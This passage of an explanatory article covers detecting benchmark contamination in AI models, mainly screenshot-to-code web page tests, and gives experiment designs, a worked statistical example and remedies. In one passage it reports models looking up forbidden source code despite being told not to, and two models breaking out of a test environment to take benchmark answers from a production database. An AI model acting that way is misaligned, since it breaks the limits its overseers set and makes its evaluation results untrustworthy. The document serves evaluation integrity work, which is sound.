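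Better evidence on pretraining comes from studies of text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch on the same data, but gave one model in each pair extra texts, including benchmark questions. They chose at random which questions to insert and how often, from once to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion words and word fragments, a single appearance was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. Larger models needed fewer repeats. But when the extra texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) similarly found that even 12 repeats of a question can stop making a significant difference after enough further training.

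One of Wei and colleagues' results supports the idea behind testing with altered pages and pictures. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences in which changing a word or two changes the right answer, contaminated models did worse on near-copies of sentences they had seen than on sentences they had never seen. So even memory from pretraining can mislead a model about an altered item, at least for text.

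### When the model has to write the answer

Park and colleagues tried one task that is closer to screenshot-to-code than choosing from four options is. LLaVA described 500 pictures in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each description was nearer to the right caption or to the caption of a picture that differed in one detail. The clean model scored 4.68 points higher on the altered pictures than on the originals. After one pass of training, three of the four contaminated versions still scored slightly higher on the altered pictures, so the method missed them. After two or three passes, the method detected every version, but the largest drop was only 4.43 points.

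Training also raised the scores on both sets of pictures, from the seventies to the high eighties, because the models had learned the task. Fine-tuning on web pages would raise scores in the same way, and a tester could mistake that improvement for memory.

Web pages pose another problem. In Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned open models on screenshots and planted random codes such as "PRJ-TQW7-2KMP" in some of them. The model had to type the code. In some runs it could read the code in the training screenshot, and in others the researchers had hidden it, so the model could only learn which code went with which screenshot. Afterwards they hid every code and ranked the right one against 19,999 others by how likely the model thought it. Their measure for a code at rank $r$ is

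$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 20{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

A code in first place scores 14.29, and one in the middle of the list scores 1. When the training screenshots didn't show the codes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a median of 14.29 after each code had appeared only four times. When the screenshots did show them, the median was 1.39 after 128 appearances, hardly better than chance, because the model had learned to copy the code instead of remembering it. Given a screenshot with a different code, it typed the new one 91.2% of the time.

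For the visible text, training on pairs of screenshots and code is mostly this kind of copying. A model could train on a page many times and remember little of its menu, while memorising class names and other code that the screenshot doesn't show. It may remember hard-to-read details better than the menu but less well than the hidden code. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made the model decode the visible text by reversing it and shifting its letters, the median exposure after four appearances rose to as much as 8.76.

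This doesn't necessarily conflict with Park and colleagues' results, in which training with the picture in view did lead to memorization, because their models had to work out an answer from the picture, which is harder than copying a line of text. It isn't clear whether rebuilding a web page is more like copying or working out an answer, and this could differ between a heading and a complicated layout.

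### A version for web pages

No published study appears to have deliberately contaminated a screenshot-to-code model to check whether the website tests detect the contamination. The experiment would be affordable with an open model of about 7 billion parameters.

1. Create 400 pages for invented companies. Give each one some unusual details, such as a distinctive menu order and brand colour, and put a random class name in its code.
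2. Divide the pages into two halves at random. Train one copy of the model on the first half and another copy on the second, mixing in the same ordinary training data.
3. Save both copies after one, two and three passes.
4. Repeat the training with other kinds of material. One version should pair screenshots with code, another the company's name with the code but no screenshot, and a third the screenshot and name with a written description but no code.
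5. Run every website test on both copies and on the original model. For each test, record how often it flags pages the model trained on and how often it flags pages the model has never seen.

Each page is then familiar to one copy and new to the other. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the first copy's average scores on the two halves, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the second copy's,

$$\text{memory effect}=\frac{(A_1-B_1)+(B_2-A_2)}{2}$$

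This is half of a difference-in-differences, with each copy as the other's control. It also removes the effect of anything both copies learned about writing web pages. Snap2Code had no control this close, because its pages weren't randomly assigned to training.

The table shows how each test could detect the training and which material seems most likely to trigger it. The last column is a prediction based mainly on the planted-code results.

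| Website test | Sign of detection | Most likely after training on |
|---|---|---|
| Request by name only | The page has details that the other copy's version lacks | Names with code |
| Search for original code | The planted class name appears | Either kind of material with code |
| Familiar against unseen pages | The memory effect is above zero | Names with code, if the screenshot is hard to read |
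| Altered pages | The reversion rate is higher on familiar pages | Names with code, or with descriptions |

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) says detectors can fail because the clean comparison set doesn't match the suspect one or because the test is too small to detect the leak. Dividing the pages at random addresses the mismatch. As for test size, if CLIP scores vary as much as they seemed to in Snap2Code, comparing 200 pages with 200 others has an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gap. Comparing the two copies' scores on the same page should detect smaller gaps, because it removes the large differences in difficulty between pages.

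Every page in a given copy should get the same number of passes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes the model saw once had a median exposure of 4.11, which rose to 6.99 when they added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. A page with one pass might similarly look better remembered if other pages in the same copy had three. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, should also follow the same schedule in every run. In their experiments, the model remembered late appearances better than early ones when the rate stayed constant, and worse when it fell over time.

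A failure in this experiment would be more informative than a success. If a test can't detect pages that the model was trained on three times just beforehand, its negative results on commercial models mean very little. A success would show that the test can work, but not that it works on YouTube's home page, which may have appeared in the pretraining data in hundreds of versions and descriptions, spread over months of training.

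Only developers can run this check on a commercial model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they insert some test items into the training data at known rates. They could then measure how much the model's score on those items rises and use the result to correct its score on the rest. The researchers simulated this with the Hubble models, using test sets of 500 questions, 30% of which had leaked. A laboratory could likewise add half of a set of invented web pages to the training data and keep the other half out for comparison.

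## Running a complete test and reporting its result

Only a developer can plant pages in a commercial model's training data. Everyone else has to combine the tests that outsiders can run, and the order matters because each step produces something a later one needs.

### The steps in order

1. Record the exact model version and its training cutoff. Write down in advance how large a gap between famous and new pages would count as evidence of memory.
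2. Choose the famous pages from a public ranking of the most visited sites. Keep those whose present design already existed before the cutoff, according to archived copies. Don't try any of them on the model first.
3. Match each famous page with a page made after the cutoff. The two should be alike in size, density and type, and the details to be altered should also start out alike. If the famous page has its search box at the top centre, its partner should too, because a web-design habit can only move a box back to where pages usually have it.
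4. Run the recall test, with an invented name for each famous one. Ask for the new sites by name as well. If the model knows details of one of them, that site isn't new to it.
5. Run both groups unaltered. If the model gets a detail wrong here, drop that detail and its counterpart on the partner page.
6. Make the same six edits to both groups, each on its own copy of the page: move the search box, move a menu item, add a card, remove a card, change the brand colour and move a footer link.
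7. Score each altered detail as drawn as shown, drawn in its familiar form or wrong in another way. On a new page, the "familiar" form is the one the page had before the edit. Anyone who settles unclear cases by eye shouldn't know which group the page came from.
8. Compare the reversion rates of the two groups. Then compare the famous sites that the model could draw from their names with those it couldn't.

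With 40 pages in each group and three runs of everything, a complete test takes 2,040 requests, of which 1,440 are for the altered pages, 240 for the unaltered pages and 360 for the recall test.

### Settings that spoil the result

A model with web access can fetch the real page, and telling it not to is poor protection. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked models to rebuild 200 open-source programs from a runnable copy and its documentation. In one experiment, they gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine judge models flagged violations in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the model had looked up the source code.

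The judges disagreed with one another on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models, so checking for cheating afterwards isn't reliable either. Yang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark should block internet access completely. This is even more important in a website test, because a model with internet access can fetch a live page's code with a single request.

The original pages and the list of edits should also be stored on a different machine from the one the model works on. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and took the answers to a security benchmark from the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

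The main run should leave out the site's name and cover the logos on both groups of pages. The name can also appear in a filename such as `youtube.png` or a button labeled "Join Spotify". A second run can restore the names and logos to match ordinary use more closely.

One run per page is too few, particularly for pages the model remembers. *DVD* (2026), which presents a way to detect reworded test questions in training data, found that models' answers vary more between runs on contaminated questions than on others. Three runs per edit are a reasonable minimum. Together they count as one observation, and the tester can record the edit as reverted if the model reverts it in at least two of the three.

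Each request also needs a new conversation. Otherwise the model may still have the unaltered page in its context when it rebuilds the altered one, and the tester may mistake details copied from the previous message for memory from training.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester makes six edits to each of 40 famous pages and 40 matched new ones. No detail has to be dropped, so each group has 240 altered details.

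| Result | Famous pages | New pages |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as shown | 132 (55%) | 168 (70%) |
| Familiar form | 84 (35%) | 48 (20%) |
| Wrong in another way | 24 (10%) | 24 (10%) |

The gap in reversion rates is 15 points. Other mistakes are equally common in both groups, so the famous pages don't seem to have been harder to draw in general. If habits and chance had the same effect on both groups, they would account for 48 of the 84 reversions on famous pages, and memory would account for the other 36.

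To find the margin of error, suppose first that the edits are independent of one another. The standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65}{240}+\frac{0.20\times0.80}{240}}\approx0.040$$

or 4.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so the gap would lie between 7 and 23.

That interval is too narrow because edits on one page tend to share the same fate. A model that recognises the page may restore several of its details, and one that doesn't may restore none. If $m$ is the number of edits per page and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

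$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+5\times0.1=1.5$$

The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 1.5, to about ±10 points. The interval for the gap now runs from 5 to 25 points, so it still excludes zero. It would include zero if the correlation were a little over 0.5.

With real results, the tester doesn't have to guess how correlated the edits on a page are. The tester calculates the difference in reversion rate between each famous page and its partner, and the standard error of those 40 differences already accounts for the correlation.

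Adding pages narrows the interval more than adding edits does. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the edits to 12 per page would narrow the interval from ±9.7 to ±8.1, while doubling the pages would narrow it to ±6.8. Without either change, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 14 points or more. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 300 pages in each group.

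The recall test helps explain the gap. Suppose the model could draw 15 of the famous sites from their names, and it reverted 42 of the 90 edits on those sites (47%) but 42 of the 150 on the other 25 (28%). This difference of 19 points (±15 or so) favours memory as the explanation, because a bad match between famous and new pages can't produce a difference among the famous pages. The 15 sites might still differ from the other 25 in other ways, such as having simpler layouts.

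### What each pattern of results supports

"High" and "low" in this table are relative to each other, and a difference counts only if it is larger than the margin of error.

| Name-only test | Reversion, famous pages | Reversion, new pages | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names beat invented ones | High | Low | The model remembers the sites and sometimes follows its memory instead of the screenshot. |
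| Real names beat invented ones | Low | Low | The model remembers the sites but follows a clear screenshot. |
| No difference | High | Low | The model may recognise the sites only when it sees them, or the groups may be badly matched. |
| Either result | High | High | Habits or neighbouring elements explain most reversions and may be hiding an effect of memory. |
| No difference | Low | Low | There is no sign of memory large enough for this test to detect. |
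| Either result | Low | High | The matching has probably failed, because memory of famous sites can't cause this. |

In the third pattern, the tester should check whether the model can name the famous sites when the logos on their pages are covered. If it can, recognition from the picture is a likely explanation. If it can't, the tester should look for differences between the two groups of pages.

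In the fourth pattern, splitting the results by type of edit may show that the model relied on memory. A gap on the brand-colour edits alone would still suggest that it did.

Two other results can accompany any row. The model may write class names from the site's own code even if it copied every altered detail correctly. It may also score higher on unaltered famous pages than on new ones without reverting more often. In that case, the model could be filling in blurred details from memory, or the famous pages could be easier to rebuild.

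### The pelican on a bicycle

A famous prompt raises the same suspicion as a famous page. Since 2024, one popular informal test of language models has been the request "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", and readers often suggest that AI laboratories train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025), the blogger who invented the test, replied that a laboratory that did this would get caught. He would ask for other creatures on other vehicles, and if those drawings were much worse, it would be obvious that the laboratory had trained for the pelican.

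Castillo (2026) ran that check in July for *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, which made 1,008 drawings. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing's animal, vehicle and action separately from 1 to 5, and the drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

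The raw scores showed no sign of special training. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. A laboratory could still have trained on the prompt without raising its score above those of easier combinations, because a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, and a bicycle needs two matching wheels, a connected frame, handlebars and pedals.

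The grid deals with this by predicting the famous cell from the rest of its row and column. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one laboratory's model beats the average model by 0.2 points on ordinary combinations, by 0.3 on pelicans with other vehicles and by 0.1 on bicycles with other animals. It is therefore 0.1 better than usual at pelicans and 0.1 worse than usual at bicycles. Its predicted lead on the pelican riding a bicycle is

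$$0.2+(0.3-0.2)+(0.1-0.2)=0.2$$

If its actual lead is 0.7, the other 0.5 is specific to that combination, and training on the prompt would be a natural explanation. Castillo estimated this extra lead for every model with a regression on all 1,008 drawings.

None of the seven extra leads was statistically significant. The largest was GLM-5.2's, at +0.35 points (p = 0.12). The models' leads on pelicans in general ranged from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was significant. On bicycles, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead of +0.27 was significant (p = 0.022), but about one of the 21 estimates should be significant by chance.

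The most important cell has only three drawings per model, which is very few. GLM-5.2's figures imply a standard error of about 0.23, so an extra lead would have to be about 0.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results make a large boost from training unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

The regression could also have missed a boost that all the laboratories shared, because it has a separate difficulty term for each of the 48 combinations and compares each model with the average model. If all seven had trained on the prompt to the same extent, the pelican on a bicycle would have looked like an easier combination. Predicting the result for that combination from the average results for pelicans and for bicycles, without the difficulty terms, could detect a shared boost. But it would confuse that boost with real differences in how well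 particular animals fit particular vehicles.

A shared pattern can be hard to interpret. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, which isn't true of any other combination. This might be because models learned from the many published examples, or because photographs of bicycles usually show the side with the chain. About 60% of all the drawings face right, and the share is especially high for bicycles, so a general tendency to draw bicycles facing right could well explain the pattern.

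A laboratory could also train on many animals and vehicles at once. This would raise scores across the whole grid, so no cell would stand out, though the model would then have learned a somewhat more general skill. The choice of judge matters less. GPT-5.6 Luna comes from the same company as one of the tested models, but a general preference for that company's drawings would raise that model's score in every cell and cancel out when cells are compared.

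Willison (2026) had occasionally tested models with other animals and vehicles, but never this thoroughly. All seven models now have successors, so the result applies to models from mid-2026.

The same design would work for websites, with the layouts of six famous sites as rows and their logos and brand colours as columns. One cell would combine YouTube's layout with YouTube's logo and colours, and the other cells in its row and column would predict its score. If the model scored higher than predicted on this true combination, that would suggest it remembers the site. The grid would have six true combinations, one for each site, so the result wouldn't depend on a single cell as Castillo's did.

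### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Evidence that a model remembers some test items isn't enough to determine how far to discount its score. *MirrorCode*, a programming benchmark from June 2026, shows why. It is a joint project of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and METR, which studies how well AI models work on their own. Models have to rebuild 25 whole programs. They can run the original program, read its documentation and see some example tests, but they can't see its code or use the web. A solution counts only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test, and on average 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end.

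The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and failed to rebuild programs that showed such signs. Epoch AI concludes that memory may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

A model that can run the original program can see what it does with any input, which explains how it can write a working copy without remembering the code. Some results also required more than recitation. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages. Gotree is a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines written in Go, so a model that had memorised it would still have had to translate it.

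One possible cause of the failures is that memory of a large program is likely to be patchy, and a few correct functions aren't enough when every test has to pass. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of program-rebuilding tasks from an AI company, adds that a model that has seen code can't necessarily recall it from the program's behaviour. Name-only tests have the same problem of direction.

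Program size also affects the results. In ProgramBench, nine models without internet access did best on small utilities such as fzf and worst on huge programs such as FFmpeg and PHP, though all of these are well known. No model completely rebuilt any of the 200 programs. If the programs flagged by MirrorCode's screen are also larger than the rest, their size could hide a benefit from memory, as the length of popular pages may have in Snap2Code.

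The strict rule for success can also hide a benefit from memory. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers nearly perfect but doesn't count as solved. A program counted as a failure could therefore be almost complete, and memory might have supplied part of it.

If the screen didn't miss anything, the successes show that models can sometimes succeed without memory. The failures show that memory isn't always enough. Neither result shows how many points memory adds, which would require comparing the share of tests passed on flagged and unflagged programs of similar size.

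Another approach is to make the memorised text less useful. Yang and colleagues required models to use a different programming language from the original program. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, as they would if those models had relied on remembered code. But the scores of all three GPT models rose, and the others hardly changed. One reason may be that the rule pushed models towards Python, which they used in 51% of runs instead of 36%, and some models may write better Python. Asking for a web page in React instead of plain HTML would have the same weakness, because scores would also depend on how well each model writes React.

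*An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, published by The Decoder, reports that at MirrorCode's launch Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch AI published its results with a warning about memorisation but didn't subtract anything from the scores for it. That seems right, since nobody had measured how much to subtract. Epoch AI also expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code, which is plausible but still a prediction.

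### Correcting a score

A tester who has measured a gap between famous and new web pages can do more than warn readers, as long as the gap is in the benchmark's own score. The 15-point gap in the worked example can't be used this way because it is a difference in how often altered details reverted, so multiplying it into a CLIP or block-match score would give a meaningless number.

Let $S$ be the published score, $f$ the share of the benchmark's pages that are famous, and $g$ the number of points that memory adds on those pages. The estimate of $g$ comes from comparing famous and matched new pages, with a suitable control's gap subtracted (difference-in-differences). The score to expect without memory is

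$$S_{\text{adjusted}}=S-f\,g$$

Suppose a model scores 88 on a test where 60% of the pages are famous, and memory adds $g$ = 5 ± 3 points on those pages (all invented numbers). The adjusted score is 88 − 0.6 × 5 = 85, and the margin from this correction is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points either way. If the interval for $g$ includes zero, publishing the original score with the interval next to it is better than subtracting an amount that may be noise.

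Every model needs its own value of $g$, because models differ in what they remember. The corrections will often be too rough to re-rank a leaderboard. The top four original scores on Design2Code are within two points of one another, so a margin of ±1.8 on each would leave the models' order undecided.

### Dropping, separating, hiding or replacing pages

Dropping suspicious pages is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on the detector's accuracy. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) checked by hand all 20 images that a strict search had flagged as overlapping with other data. The matches showed different patients in the same type of scan, with at most one doubtful case, so dropping all 20 automatically would have discarded at least 19 images needlessly. Xu recommends inspecting flagged images or giving them less weight, and using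 the less affected benchmark where there is a choice.

Dropping pages causes problems even when the detector is right. Losing 30 of 100 pages widens the margin of error by about 20%. It also changes the difficulty of the test, because famous pages tend to be much larger than others. Different models have also memorized different pages, so dropping every page that any model has memorized may leave very few, while dropping a different set for each model makes their scores hard to compare.

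Reporting familiar and unfamiliar pages separately keeps all the data and lets readers use whichever score fits their task. This is usually the best choice for an existing benchmark. It requires finding matched new pages, and each score has a wider margin of error than the combined one. The new pages also stop being new over time, as Snap2Code's have.

A private test set prevents models from training on the test, at least for a while, but making one can take a lot of work. For SRE-Bench, which tests how well models analyse programs without their source code, experts wrote 19 programs from scratch. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this took more than 5,000 hours, or over 260 hours per program. The team then added different protections against analysis to turn the 19 programs into 262 test files, about 14 per program. An invented web page would take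 far less time to make, and a tester could also edit it to produce more versions, although 14 versions of one page give less information than 14 different pages.

Outsiders can't check a private test set for mistakes, and testing a closed model means sending the private screenshots to the company that runs it. Private items also aren't necessarily new to the model. MirrorCode has three private programs, which prevents anyone from training on those exact tasks, but if the programs are open source like the others, models may still have seen their code.

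Private sets also tend to be small. Two of the 15 programs on MirrorCode's leaderboard are private, and each program gets three runs in each of two languages, so 12 of a model's 90 runs are on private programs. A difference between those runs and the other 78 would have to be very large to be meaningful, because the 12 runs cover only two programs.

The remaining option is to replace the pages regularly, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, describes as prevention rather than detection. The replacement has to continue, because a benchmark that is clean today may be in a later web crawl. Each new edition also requires running every model again, including old ones that their developers may have withdrawn. This would be expensive for MirrorCode, where a single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Web pages are much cheaper to run, so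 most of the work would be collecting and matching them.

Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. Keeping a third of the old pages in each new edition would link the scores, but models may have seen some of those pages. The alternative is to abandon the old benchmark, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but that leaves no link with earlier scores.

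Whichever option a benchmark's maintainers choose, other people need enough information to judge the result. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording the kind of contamination the audit looked for, the access the tester had, the data used to calibrate the detector, how often the detector raises false alarms, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. For a website test, the record should also include the screenshots exactly as the model received them and archived copies of the live pages that confirm each familiar detail, because those pages will change.
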